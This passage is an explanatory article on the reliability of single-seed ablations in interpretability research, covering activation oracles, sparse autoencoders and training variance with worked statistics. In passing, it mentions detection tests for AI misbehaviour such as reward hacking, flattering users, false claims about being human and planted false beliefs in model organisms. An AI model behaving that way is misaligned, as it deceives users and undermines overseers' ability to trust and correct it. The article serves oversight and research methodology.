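# How far single-seed ablations in interpretability research can be trusted

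## What a single training run can and cannot show

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Many interpretability tools are now neural networks too, so researchers have to decide what data to train them on and how much of each kind to use. They often decide by ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. For example, a team trains the tool once with a certain dataset and once without it, gives both versions the same test, and recommends whichever scored higher.

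A number called the seed fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the data. A different seed produces a different network with a somewhat different score. Runs cost money, so papers often report only one per version, a design called a single-seed ablation. The result may reveal something about the data, or only which of the two networks scored better.

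### Tools with recipes of their own

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Later layers compute from these numbers, so whatever the model works out about the text along the way must be somewhere in them, but people cannot read it directly. Inspecting the numbers one at a time helps little because a single neuron often responds to several concepts with no obvious connection, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

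One response is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns a list of activations h into a longer list z in which most entries are zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. Each entry of z stands for one feature, ideally a recognisable concept. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

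‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large collection of activations. The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second grows with the total size of the entries in z and so pushes most of them to zero. Someone has to choose λ, the size of the dictionary and the text that supplies the activations, and there are several competing designs of encoder.

Activation oracles answer questions in plain language, without a dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by training a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original on a film review, for example, and record activations from one of its layers. They then add these to the copy's own activations, at placeholder positions in a prompt that asks whether the review is positive, and train the copy to answer correctly. They hope the copy will also answer questions it wasn't trained on, such as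 which secret word a model has learned to hint at but never say.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their main version on about a million examples: 64,000 questions about a model's instructions, 336,000 yes/no classification questions, and 600,000 exercises in predicting the text just before or after the activations. A training mixture is the set of datasets a model learns from and the share of each, here roughly 6, 34 and 60 percent. They say they did not tune the shares extensively, so a better mixture may well exist. The mixture is part of the recipe, which is the full procedure that produces a model, including the data, settings and code but not the seed, and each run of a recipe produces a checkpoint.

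### Removing a component and removing a dataset

Researchers use the word "ablation" for two experiments that differ a good deal in what chance can do to them.

In the older use of "ablation", the experimenter switches off part of a finished model without retraining it. Barez and colleagues describe the general method, activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the model on an input, replaces a component's activations with zeros, their average or values from another input, and measures how much the output changes. The outputs with and without the replacement come from the same weights, so random variation in training cannot explain the difference between them. The experimenter can also repeat the test on thousands of inputs with little computation beyond running the model. The test does not show whether the same component would matter in a model trained from another seed.

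A dataset cannot simply be removed from a finished model, because training has spread its influence over the weights. To learn what it contributed, the experimenter has to train again without it. Each arm of the comparison (here, each training mixture) therefore needs its own run, which took Karvonen and colleagues about 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours of H200 time for a 70-billion-parameter one. The resulting weights differ both because one arm lacked the dataset and because of random variation between runs. Using the same seed for both arms does not remove that variation. The initial weights may match, but once the datasets differ, the two runs no longer train on the same examples in the same order.

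### Two claims that share a table

Saying that a model scored higher is a claim about one checkpoint, whereas saying that its training mixture is better is a claim about the recipe. The table of scores looks the same in both cases, and authors easily switch from one claim to the other.

BERT, an early language model from Google, features in thousands of papers, but most of the published results rested on a handful of released checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) argued that such results hold for the checkpoints tested, but that it is often unclear whether they hold for the training procedure. So they trained BERT afresh 25 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. On most tasks the original model's score fell within the range of the 25 new ones, but it beat all of them on one task and did worse on another. They thought chance and small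 differences in setup might both have played a part.

One run is enough to support a claim about a particular checkpoint, because the claim is only about that checkpoint. Such claims are useful in their own right. Someone who downloads a released oracle to audit a model wants to know how good that oracle is and has no reason to care how oracles trained with other seeds would have turned out.

A claim about a training recipe is advice to people who will train their own models. They will get different checkpoints, so they need to know the distribution of scores the recipe produces. A single run gives one sample from that distribution, which Sellam and colleagues summarise by the average score over all seeds, θ.

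In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) acknowledge that they overlooked variation between seeds while training models to reason in Greek. For weeks, they compared recipes by single scores and built new corpora to improve them. When recipe B scored lower than recipe A, they concluded that B was worse, without checking whether a second run of A would get the same score. When they finally retrained one configuration with only the seed changed, the score moved by more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

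### What an error bar over questions leaves out

Suppose a team trains a tool five times, changing only the seed, and tests each checkpoint on the same 2,000 questions. The scores are 70, 71, 71, 73 and 75 percent, with a mean of 72.

- The **standard deviation** describes how far individual runs typically lie from the mean. Square each run's distance from 72 and add them up (16), divide by the number of runs minus one (4), and take the square root: 2 points.
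- The **standard error** describes how far the mean of these five runs is likely to lie from the mean of endlessly many. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, 2/√5, or about 0.9 points.
- A 95 percent **confidence interval** is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. With only five runs it extends about 2.8 standard errors to either side of the mean, so here from 69.5 to 74.5.

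A single score contains no information about the spread between runs. With only one run, the formula for the sample variance divides zero by zero.

A team with one run can still report an error bar, but it can mislead readers. If the team's only run was the one that scored 75, and the 2,000 questions are treated as a random draw from all the questions the test might have contained, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2000), or just under 1 point. The confidence interval then runs from 73.1 to 76.9. If a second team reports the run that scored 70, its interval runs from 68.0 to 72.0. The intervals do not overlap, and the difference would be significant on a standard test. The two checkpoints do differ, but both came from the same recipe, so the difference between the recipes is exactly zero.

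A line of algebra shows what happened. Let M be the score a run obtained, L the score its checkpoint would obtain on an endless supply of questions, and θ the recipe's average over seeds. Then

M − θ = (M − L) + (L − θ).

The first bracket is item sampling error, the uncertainty from using a finite set of questions. The second is the luck of the run, and training variance is how much that luck varies from seed to seed. An error bar over questions estimates the likely size of the first bracket but not the second. Asking 200,000 questions instead of 2,000 would shrink the bar to a tenth of its width but would not change the five-point gap between the two runs.

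*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports this pattern in real image generators. Across 25 training seeds, with ten rounds of image sampling for each, retraining moved the quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos likewise put their training variance at roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error that a benchmark of their size implies. But in *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of how training recipes affect what models learn, evaluation sampling made up most of the noise within a single protocol. The larger source of noise depends on the test and the model, and a team with one run per arm cannot tell which it is.

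"Three seeds" in a table note may not mean three training runs, because seeds also govern how a finished model picks its output words. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, reports three runs of one finished model under different seeds, with standard deviations below half a point on every task measured. The model was set to pick its most probable word every time, so little could vary. The paper warns against using that figure to judge differences between models and recommends intervals computed across test items, which is right for comparing finished models. Repeated testing of a finished model does not measure training variance. Karvonen and colleagues asked an oracle about each of their 1,750 held-out classification examples three times, in different wordings, which measures the oracle more precisely but adds no training run.

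### The inference in four premises

The step from "mixture A scored higher than mixture B" to "mixture A is better" needs all of the following.

1. **The score would repeat under another seed.** If it would not, A's lead may belong to a lucky run, and the next person to train on A may not see it.
2. **The arms differed only in the mixture.** If they also differed in the number of examples, say, or in the care spent on tuning, that difference may have produced the lead.
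3. **Nobody selected the comparison after seeing the results.** If somebody did, the lead is the survivor of a search, and a long enough search finds leads among identical recipes.
4. **The models and tasks tested represent those the claim is about.** If they do not, the result can be correct and still fail on the next model or the next task.

An apparent benefit of more training data can disappear when training is repeated with other seeds. In the competition entry *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error rate under the submitted seed fell from 4.9 to 3.5 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. With three new seeds at each of the four training set sizes, the average error stayed within a tenth of a percentage point of 4 percent.

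Other comparisons hold up when the seed changes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that among fairly similar autoencoder variants, the winner changed with the training seed on 25 of 34 metrics, but one seed was broadly enough to compare variants with much larger differences. *The Free-Recipe Limit* finds that in mixture ablations, the effects of which data was included mostly held across seeds, while the effects of how the data was arranged did not. A single-seed result can therefore be useful, but its value depends on how large the lead is relative to the variance between seeds, which a single run cannot measure.

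Running more seeds does not test the other premises. Kirouane and Petrocheilos at one point saw results suggesting that smaller corpora were better, but the subsets came from different versions of the corpus, so they differed in more than size. More reruns would not have separated the effect of size from those other differences. Karvonen and colleagues faced a related problem because adding a dataset to an oracle's mixture also adds examples, so they ran an extra comparison with the total held at 400,000.

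Selection is harder for a reader to detect, because papers usually omit the discarded comparisons. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's standing problems. Authors often show results on chosen examples or on capabilities where a method does well, and may leave out the failures. Researchers can guard against this by recording a prediction before they run the experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did so before testing whether picking training examples for the structure of their reasoning beats picking them at random. They predicted a gain of more than 2 points. The two arms differed by half a point, which was hard to present as a success given the recorded prediction.

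The least settled of the four premises is that the tested models represent the rest. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that interpretability researchers mostly want general truths but study particular models, and that nobody has clear principles for what a representative sample of language models would be. Barez and colleagues note that most evidence on sparse autoencoder variants comes from two model families, Llama and Gemma. For activation oracles, extra seeds cannot test this premise, because a new seed changes the oracle but not the model whose activations it reads. A hundred reseeded oracles for Qwen3-8B would still be evidence about Qwen3-8B alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four different models, which does bear on the premise.

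## How interpretability papers compare training mixtures

Karvonen and colleagues used those four models to test how the training mixture affects an oracle. Two later projects took parts of their recipe and compared their own mixtures, with different numbers of runs and different error bars. The three studies show how differently researchers can support the same kind of claim, but they cannot show what is usual in interpretability research, because Karvonen also co-wrote the second and commented on a draft of the third.

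### Adding datasets one at a time

Karvonen and colleagues compared four arms. The first was the original model, which had no training as an oracle but received the activations and the questions. They trained the second on 64,000 examples of questions about system prompts, the instructions that tell an assistant how to behave in a conversation. The third added the yes/no classification questions to that data, for a total of 400,000 examples, and the fourth also added the exercises in predicting nearby text, for a total of about a million.

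The models were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5. Some tests existed for only one or two of these models, and the results cover twelve combinations of model and test.

Most of the tests use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that there is a right answer to check. One of these tests, Taboo, is the search for the secret word. For another, PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They then gave the model a sentence containing only a person's name, passed the activations to the oracle, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food or sport. The text does not contain the answer, so the oracle has to find it in the activations or guess. In other tests, the oracle has to identify the user's gender or an instruction hidden in encoded text, or answer yes/no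 questions from datasets outside the training mixture.

The full mixture scored best in ten of the twelve combinations and was within error of the best score in the other two. On PersonaQA, accuracy for the models with public weights rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with the full mixture. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but all its training mixtures performed within error of one another, so that result is no reason to prefer a million examples to 64,000. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have learned the biographies differently, or that differences in oracle training were responsible. For instance, they updated all of Claude's weights but trained only a small set of added weights for the other oracles, and they read Claude's activations from one layer instead of three.

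A rise in scores across the four arms combines several effects. The step from the first arm to the second compares no training with some, and the untrained models may have scored near chance on classification partly because the prompt format was unfamiliar. The yes/no questions in the third arm resemble the classification tests, so Karvonen and colleagues expected them to help there. The last step is better evidence about the effect of variety, because predicting nearby text doesn't resemble any of the tests. But it also adds 600,000 examples, which is why there is an extra comparison at 400,000 examples.

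The detailed results vary more than the ten-out-of-twelve figure suggests. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions did poorly at both Taboo and PersonaQA, and adding the other datasets improved it greatly. On the three secret-keeping tests for Gemma and Llama, oracles trained on the same narrow mixture already scored within the standard error of the best competing methods that use the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that how much added variety helps depends on the model and the task.

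Neither the paper's main text nor its appendix with the detailed ablations mentions a repeated training run or a training seed. The paper describes repetition only in testing. It rewords the classification questions, and it averages five runs for each result in a separate audit, where an AI agent uses the oracle to work out what a model was fine-tuned on. "Within error" therefore most likely refers to uncertainty from the test questions.

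PersonaQA has 100 people with six attributes each, which makes 600 possible questions. If the test uses all of them, the standard error from the choice of questions at 14 percent accuracy is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 600), or about 1.4 points. That is too small to explain a rise from 5 percent to 14. It could matter when two trained arms are only a few points apart, and random variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty. The twelve combinations also provide less evidence than twelve independent trials would, because they share oracles. Gemma's full-mixture oracle was used for the Taboo, gender, PersonaQA and classification tests, so one lucky training run could have raised several curves together.

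Karvonen and colleagues write in their ICML abstract that adding datasets "yields consistent further improvements". In their summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, they make the stronger claim that oracles "can be improved simply by scaling training data quantity and diversity". They support this claim about the training recipe with a pattern across models and tests, but do not measure how much any one score would change on a second run.

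### Three runs of each recipe

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to correct two faults in the original oracles, which often invent details or give answers too generic to check. They worked with Qwen3-8B and built AObench, a benchmark of eleven tests with scores adjusted for chance. For the baseline, they retrained Karvonen and colleagues' recipe instead of reusing the earlier paper's score. They trained every run on 50 million tokens with the same learning rate.

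They first replaced the questions about system prompts, because they thought many of the answers could not easily be recovered from the activations and that training on them might therefore reward guessing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of Qwen's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was supposed to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. In a separate arm, they kept the old questions and changed the text used in the prediction exercises from web pages to reasoning that Qwen had written.

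They trained both of these arms and the baseline with seeds 7, 13 and 137. Their charts show each run as a dot, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the mean over seeds.

| Recipe | AObench score | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.244 | 3 |
| New questions only | 0.310 | 3 |
| New prediction text only | 0.274 | 3 |
| All changes | 0.435 | several "where compute allowed" |

These intervals do reflect training variance, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. For three runs, the usual small-sample method puts the ends of the interval 4.3 standard errors from the mean, compared with 2.8 for the five runs in the earlier example.

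In a standard test with three runs per arm, the difference between the means is statistically significant only if it is more than about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs. That standard deviation would have to be below 0.029 for the gain of 0.066 from the new questions to be significant, and below 0.013 for the gain of 0.030 from the new prediction text.

An interval over seeds also doesn't capture uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Every run in both arms was evaluated on the same questions, so if they happen to suit one mixture, its advantage will appear under every seed and the spread between seeds won't reflect the bias. Bauer and colleagues also warn that the language models they used as judges are noisy on open-ended answers.

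Bauer and colleagues built the full recipe in steps. After the new questions, they added the new prediction text and fed the oracle activations from five adjacent layers, and finally they doubled the strength of the injected activations. On the page for the released model *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-best-steering2p0*, ceselder reports a mean score of 0.414 over four seeds before the injection change and 0.437 from a single seed after it. Two more seeds were still in progress when the training machine went out of service. At that point, the estimated gain of about 0.02 from stronger injection came from comparing one run with the mean of four.

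The two changes to the training mixture produced gains of 0.066 and 0.030 when tested separately, which add up to about half of the total rise from 0.244 to 0.435. The other changes affect which activations the oracle receives and how strongly.

Even that addition assumes that each data change would help as much in the presence of the other. Bauer and colleagues caution that it may not, because both new datasets come from Qwen's own reasoning, and the new questions may already teach some of what the new prediction text has to offer. Write S for the mean score of an arm. The overlap then shows up in

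S(both) − S(questions only) − S(text only) + S(neither).

If the gains add, this is zero, and an oracle with only the two data changes should score 0.340. A lower score would mean that the changes partly duplicate each other. The stacked recipe shows no sign of a large overlap. Adding the two data gains to the baseline, along with the gain of about 0.05 that Bauer and colleagues measured for five-layer input, gives 0.390. The recipe's score before the injection change was slightly higher, at 0.414. But the extra layers may help more with the new data than with the old, which would hide an overlap.

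The new questions also differ from the old ones in several ways: they ask about the model's reasoning instead of its instructions, they use text that the model produced, and a newer language model wrote them. The comparison is good evidence for choosing this dataset over the old one on Qwen3-8B, but it does not show which difference helped. The ICML abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* presents the data changes as two principles: training on questions that the activations can answer, and avoiding questions that the surrounding text gives away. Each could plausibly explain the gain, but testing them separately would take further arms, such as one that applies the new kind of question to the old text.

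Hallucination at first got worse as Bauer and colleagues stacked their changes, even though the average score rose. They attribute this to the new questions, which taught the oracle to make specific claims that a judge could mark as false. The old oracle's answers had often been too vague for that. At that stage, a user who cares mainly about invented details would have had some reason to keep the baseline, even though every seed in the higher-scoring arm was a genuine replication.

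Someone who downloads one of these oracles gets a single run. In *qwen3-8b-ao-v3-abl2b-layer22*, ceselder offers an oracle from the arm that reads layer 22 instead of layer 18, and identifies it by its recipe's name. The paper reports an average gain of 0.025 over seeds from that change, but the downloaded checkpoint's own gain may be smaller or larger.

### An even mix and a test with forty items

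*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to take on an additional role, called the observer, which answers questions about what the model has done or will do as an assistant. The observer and the assistant share the same weights, so nobody has to extract activations and pass them to a separate oracle.

The observer was trained on two datasets of 24,950 examples each. In the first, it saw a user's request and predicted something about the assistant's reply. For the second, the researchers instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and then removed that instruction from the record, so the observer had to answer questions about the reply without being told the trait.

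The observer was tested on five kinds of misbehaviour, including flattering the user by changing an ethical judgement, giving false answers to questions with a harmful purpose, and reward hacking (here, cheating to pass a coding test). The metric is AUROC, the probability that the observer rates a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The headline result is the unweighted average over the five tests.

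An even mix of the two datasets scored 0.904, against 0.890 for the hidden-trait data alone and 0.878 for the prediction data alone. An appendix lists the even mix at 0.907, and the difference of 0.003 is about a fifth of the mix's lead over the hidden-trait data. The mix is even by number of examples, but hidden-trait answers are longer and supply 79 percent of the tokens the observer learns to produce. Measured in tokens, the best-scoring mix was therefore close to the hidden-trait data alone.

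The authors acknowledge that some of their tests are small. The reward-hacking test has 20 cases of cheating and 20 innocent ones, which form 400 pairs of one cheating and one innocent case. Their main observer scored 0.985, equivalent to ranking 394 of the 400 pairs correctly. If one cheating case fell from the top of the ranking to below all the innocent ones, the observer would get 20 more pairs wrong and its score would fall by 0.05. The five-test average would then fall by 0.01, which is most of the even mix's 0.014 lead in the main text.

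A standard approximation gives the expected size of this item sampling error. For an AUROC of A, with n positive and n negative cases,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / n².

The last two terms in the brackets account for overlap between the pairs. Each case appears in 20 pairs, so an unusual case affects all 20. With n = 20 and A = 0.985, the standard error is about 0.020. At a score of 0.90, it would be 0.051. Dividing by five gives the effect on the average, 0.004 and 0.010. These figures may be somewhat off because the formula assumes 40 independent cases, but the cases are one cheating step and one innocent step from each of 20 coding attempts.

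The test of false answers to harmful questions adds more to this error than reward hacking does. It has 146 items, but the observer scored only 0.814 on it, and scores in the middle of the range are less certain than scores near 1. The same formula gives a standard error of 0.036, which contributes 0.007 to the standard error of the average. Together, the two tests give a single arm's average a standard error of about 0.008, before counting the other three tests. Part of the error cancels when two arms answer the same questions, but how much depends on whether they fail on the same ones, which can't be determined from the averages.

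Training variance is harder to judge because the paper describes no repeated runs for the mixture comparison. It plots each arm's score as training proceeds and finds that the even mix scales best. But if the points on a curve are successive checkpoints of one run, that run's random variation affects them all, so a lead at many points does not amount to many independent confirmations.

The paper does contain indirect evidence of how much scores vary between runs. It reports results for fine-tuning the assistant on general honesty data, one of the methods compared with the observer, at three learning rates with three batch sizes each. At a given learning rate, changing the batch size moved the five-test average by at most 0.007. Because a new batch size alters the course of training, this suggests that the average isn't very sensitive to small changes, which makes a lead of 0.014 or 0.017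 more believable. The reward-hacking score alone moved by as much as 0.033. However, honesty training uses different data, and three batch sizes are a poor substitute for several seeds of the observer itself.

### The same data in an activation oracle

The authors also tested whether their observer data would make a good training mixture for an activation oracle. Using an existing recipe by Choi and colleagues, they trained one oracle on the recipe's original mixture, which consists mostly of questions about the user and exercises in predicting nearby text, and another on the observer data. Both oracles then judged transcripts from the observer-trained assistant.

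| Test (AUROC) | Original oracle mixture | Observer data |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 0.829 | 0.763 |
| False answers to harmful questions | 0.914 | 0.903 |
| Reward hacking | 0.808 | 0.950 |
| False claims about being human or running code | 0.856 | 0.712 |
| Estimates swayed by the model's values | 0.838 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.817 |

Training on the observer data gave lower scores on four tests and a much higher score on reward hacking. Without the reward-hacking test, the averages would be 0.859 and 0.783, and the gap between them would grow from 0.032 to 0.076. The authors generated new transcripts for this comparison, so the number of reward-hacking cases may not have been exactly 40. If it was similar, the observer data's best result comes from the smallest test, and giving that test less weight would strengthen the overall conclusion. The two training runs remain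 a source of doubt, because a weak run on the observer data could have lowered all four of its other scores.

The reversal also matters for anyone who wants to reuse a mixture, because which mixture is better depends on the tool being trained. Data that worked well for training the observer was the worse choice for an oracle, even though both tools answer questions about the same family of assistant and are evaluated on the same kinds of test.

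The authors limit this result with the words "At least for these checkpoints", which is the most that one run per arm can support. They state the observer result without that limit, writing that training "benefits from both kinds of data", although the lead in that result is less than half as large.

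## How much scores move when only the seed changes

The observer's lead of 0.014 means little if retraining the same recipe with a new seed could change the score by that much. Among studies that retrained a recipe this way, one found that scores varied by nearly eight percentage points, and another found that they hardly changed.

The concern predates trained interpretability tools. In 2020 and 2021, Dodge et al., McCoy et al. and Mosbach et al. studied fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model is adapted to a new task. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) reports that these studies found that slight changes in random factors can lead to substantially different outcomes.

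### What a seed controls and what it leaves out

A seed can control the initial weights, the order of the data and, in recipes that use dropout, which units are randomly switched off at each step. In a network trained from scratch, all the initial weights are random. Full fine-tuning starts every run from the same trained model and adjusts all its weights, so a new seed mainly changes the order of the examples.

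Most activation oracles use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which falls between the two. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 32, A and B together contain about 262,000 numbers, while W contains 16.8 million. Training usually starts with B at zero and A at random values. The correction is then zero, so every run starts with the same behaviour. But A differs between seeds and determines which changes B can make in the early steps, so the runs diverge as training proceeds.

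Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same result on another machine. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. Adding the 4s together first and then adding 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Graphics processors split large sums into parts, and different processors split them differently. Each difference is tiny, but it carries into every later training step.

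Liu and Chen (2026) ran into this problem while testing interpretability methods in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in language models, including the small model GPT-2, that do nothing on the test prompts but can become active when a researcher replaces some of the model's activations. The replacement may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen measured how well various detectors identify those cases. Some of the replacements came from distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a meaningful direction in the activations. GPT-2's weights stayed fixed, but the search itself includes a short training run.

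Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration with the same seed and code, moving it from a consumer graphics card to a data-centre processor. Among the replacements that produced the expected answer, the AUROC of an existing detector fell from 0.72 to 0.51, which is close to guessing, and that of their own detector fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The standard approximation for AUROC gives the existing detector's fall a standard error of about 0.04, so the fall is around five times what a fresh draw of similar cases would typically produce. The number of successes that depended on a planted pathway also dropped, from 246 to 66. Liu and Chen attribute the changes to differences in how the two machines carried out the optimisation and some matrix calculations. On a broader test that also included unsuccessful replacements, their detector scored 1.00 on both machines.

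The 0.21 shift comes from one configuration on two machines, so it is an example of what can happen, not an estimate of the usual shift. Liu and Chen responded by reporting only averages over many configurations. In a comparison of training mixtures, the risk is that the two arms run on different types of processor. The hardware difference would then affect the result even though the seeds matched.

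### Three runs of a recipe for reasoning in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. Their study is not interpretability work, but it uses LoRA (r = 32). They ran the training three times on about 60,000 examples of worked reasoning, changing the seed but keeping the same settings and number of steps. The seed set the starting values of LoRA's A matrix and the order of the examples. During testing, the model always chose its most probable next token, so sampling added no randomness.

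| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Words of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The overall scores span 7.7 points when only the seed changes. The researchers took this as their noise floor, the spread of results when nothing of interest has changed. An earlier comparison of two recipes had found a gap of 6.3 points, which could therefore have come from the seed alone. By their count, the test overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

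Relative to its mean, the length of the model's reasoning varied slightly more between seeds than the score did (a range of 14 percent, against 10 percent for the score), although Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat length as stable. Length is still the more dependable measure here because training changed it so much. The original model used a median of 1,010 words, and the fine-tuned one used about 150. That drop is about forty times the 20-word range between seeds, whereas the differences in score they were trying to explain were smaller than the score's range between seeds. A metric can therefore be precise enough for one comparison and too noisy for another, so a seed test can't establish whether it is noisy in general.

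The paper also reports the share of reasoning in Greek, which was 1.00 under all three seeds. As the paper acknowledges, this score was at its maximum, so it had little room to vary.

The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even at the lower end, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points (2.3 × √2), enough to hide many of the gains that papers report. The interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two of these are nearly identical and the third is far below them, which doesn't look much like a bell curve. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the recipe may instead fail occasionally.

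Another reason their figure may not apply to oracles is that their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They leave open whether this routing makes training more sensitive to the seed. Qwen3-8B, which Bauer and colleagues used for their oracles, has no such routing.

### Fifty language models trained from scratch

Researchers need many more than three runs to learn how often runs go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained nine new versions at each size, for a total of ten seeds per size including the originals. Each run started from new random weights and trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens in a new order. Because their code shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, each seed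 also produced sequences that appeared in no other run.

They describe accuracy as generally consistent across seeds at a given size. Their charts show the median and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the runs. With ten runs, this range largely leaves out the two or three worst, so a recipe that occasionally fails can still look very stable.

For this reason, their separate search for outliers is more informative. They looked for runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size on four tests where models of every size beat chance. Only two of the 50 runs were that far from the mean, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both had a sudden spike in training loss.

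Of the two failed runs, seed 4 did much worse than seed 3. van der Wal and colleagues fitted the average accuracy of each 410-million-parameter run using statistics of its weights during training, with accuracy expressed in standard deviations across the ten seeds. The fitted value is −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3, and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight seeds. Converting these values to percentage points would require the original standard deviation, so they show how the runs compare with one another but not how many points of accuracy separate them.

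A rule based on standard deviations can also miss failures, because bad runs inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. If two runs in ten fell equally far below eight identical ones, each would be only about two standard deviations from the mean, however large the drop. The loss curve is a useful second check, even for a team with only one run. Statistics of the weights gave an earlier sign of both failures, differing from those of the other runs long before the scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably from those statistics, which is too late to save much computation.

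Runs with similar accuracy could still answer individual questions differently. van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with seed 0 using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question has four options and both models spread their answers evenly, c is 0.25 and p is 0.625, so the models would disagree on more than a third of the questions. A steady average score across seeds is therefore weak evidence of which particular questions a model can answer.

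These models learned from scratch, while an oracle starts from a trained language model and learns one more task. So the experiment is better evidence that training runs sometimes fail than of how often oracle runs fail.

### Twenty-one models with false beliefs about cakes

In the experiment closest to interpretability practice, scores hardly moved. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained model organisms from OLMo2-1B, a small open language model. One family learned eight false facts about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. They trained this family with seven methods and used three data orders for each method, which gave 21 models.

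They then tried to discover what the models had learned. For the activation oracle, they ran each model and its version from before this training on 20 prompts unrelated to cakes, and gave it the differences between the two sets of activations. The oracle answered general questions about what these differences contained. A language model that had not been given the answer used the oracle's descriptions to guess how the model had changed, and another language model judged the guess.

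They also used the logit lens, which converts activations into word probabilities, and measured how much probability fell on words related to the false facts. In a third test, activation steering, they added the activation differences to the model's activations while it wrote, to see whether the text revealed the false beliefs.

Szablewski and colleagues found that these scores varied very little within almost every group of three models that differed only in data order. In the few exceptions, the scores still varied much less than they did across training methods. They conclude that randomness in training does not explain the differences between methods.

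The interpretability scores appear only in a chart, but a table gives the behavioural results, showing how often each model stated a false fact in response to 435 questions about cakes. In the most variable group the rates were 29.7, 24.1 and 23.0 percent, and in the steadiest they were 29.0, 29.2 and 27.8 percent. Pooled over all seven groups, the standard deviation between data orders is about 2.1 points. The standard error of a single rate, from the choice of questions and the random sampling of answers, is between 2.0 and 2.3 points, so the table shows no clear training variance in behaviour. A modest amount could still be present, because all the models answered the same questions, and the part of the standard error they share doesn't add to the differences between them.

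This result deserves at least as much weight as the Greek one because it covers 21 models instead of three and its tests include an activation oracle. It is evidence against concluding from the Greek study that all scores from fine-tuned models swing by several points.

Szablewski and colleagues varied only the order of the data between runs. They used full fine-tuning, so there was no random matrix A to vary, as there would be in training most oracles. They also changed the data order only for the models under study, not for the oracle. The result suggests that an oracle's score doesn't depend much on which copy of a model organism it reads, but it doesn't show how much two oracles trained with the same recipe would differ.

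The behaviour that Szablewski and colleagues chose also limits the test. They note that the false facts about cakes are generally hard to detect with these methods, and that they lacked the resources to repeat the test on their other two families. With the logit lens, words related to the false facts never received more than 0.024 of the probability on average in the original runs, which leaves little room for scores to differ. The equivalent figure reached 0.687 for a family that brings up submarines whenever the subject is military.

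### Why some scores move more than others

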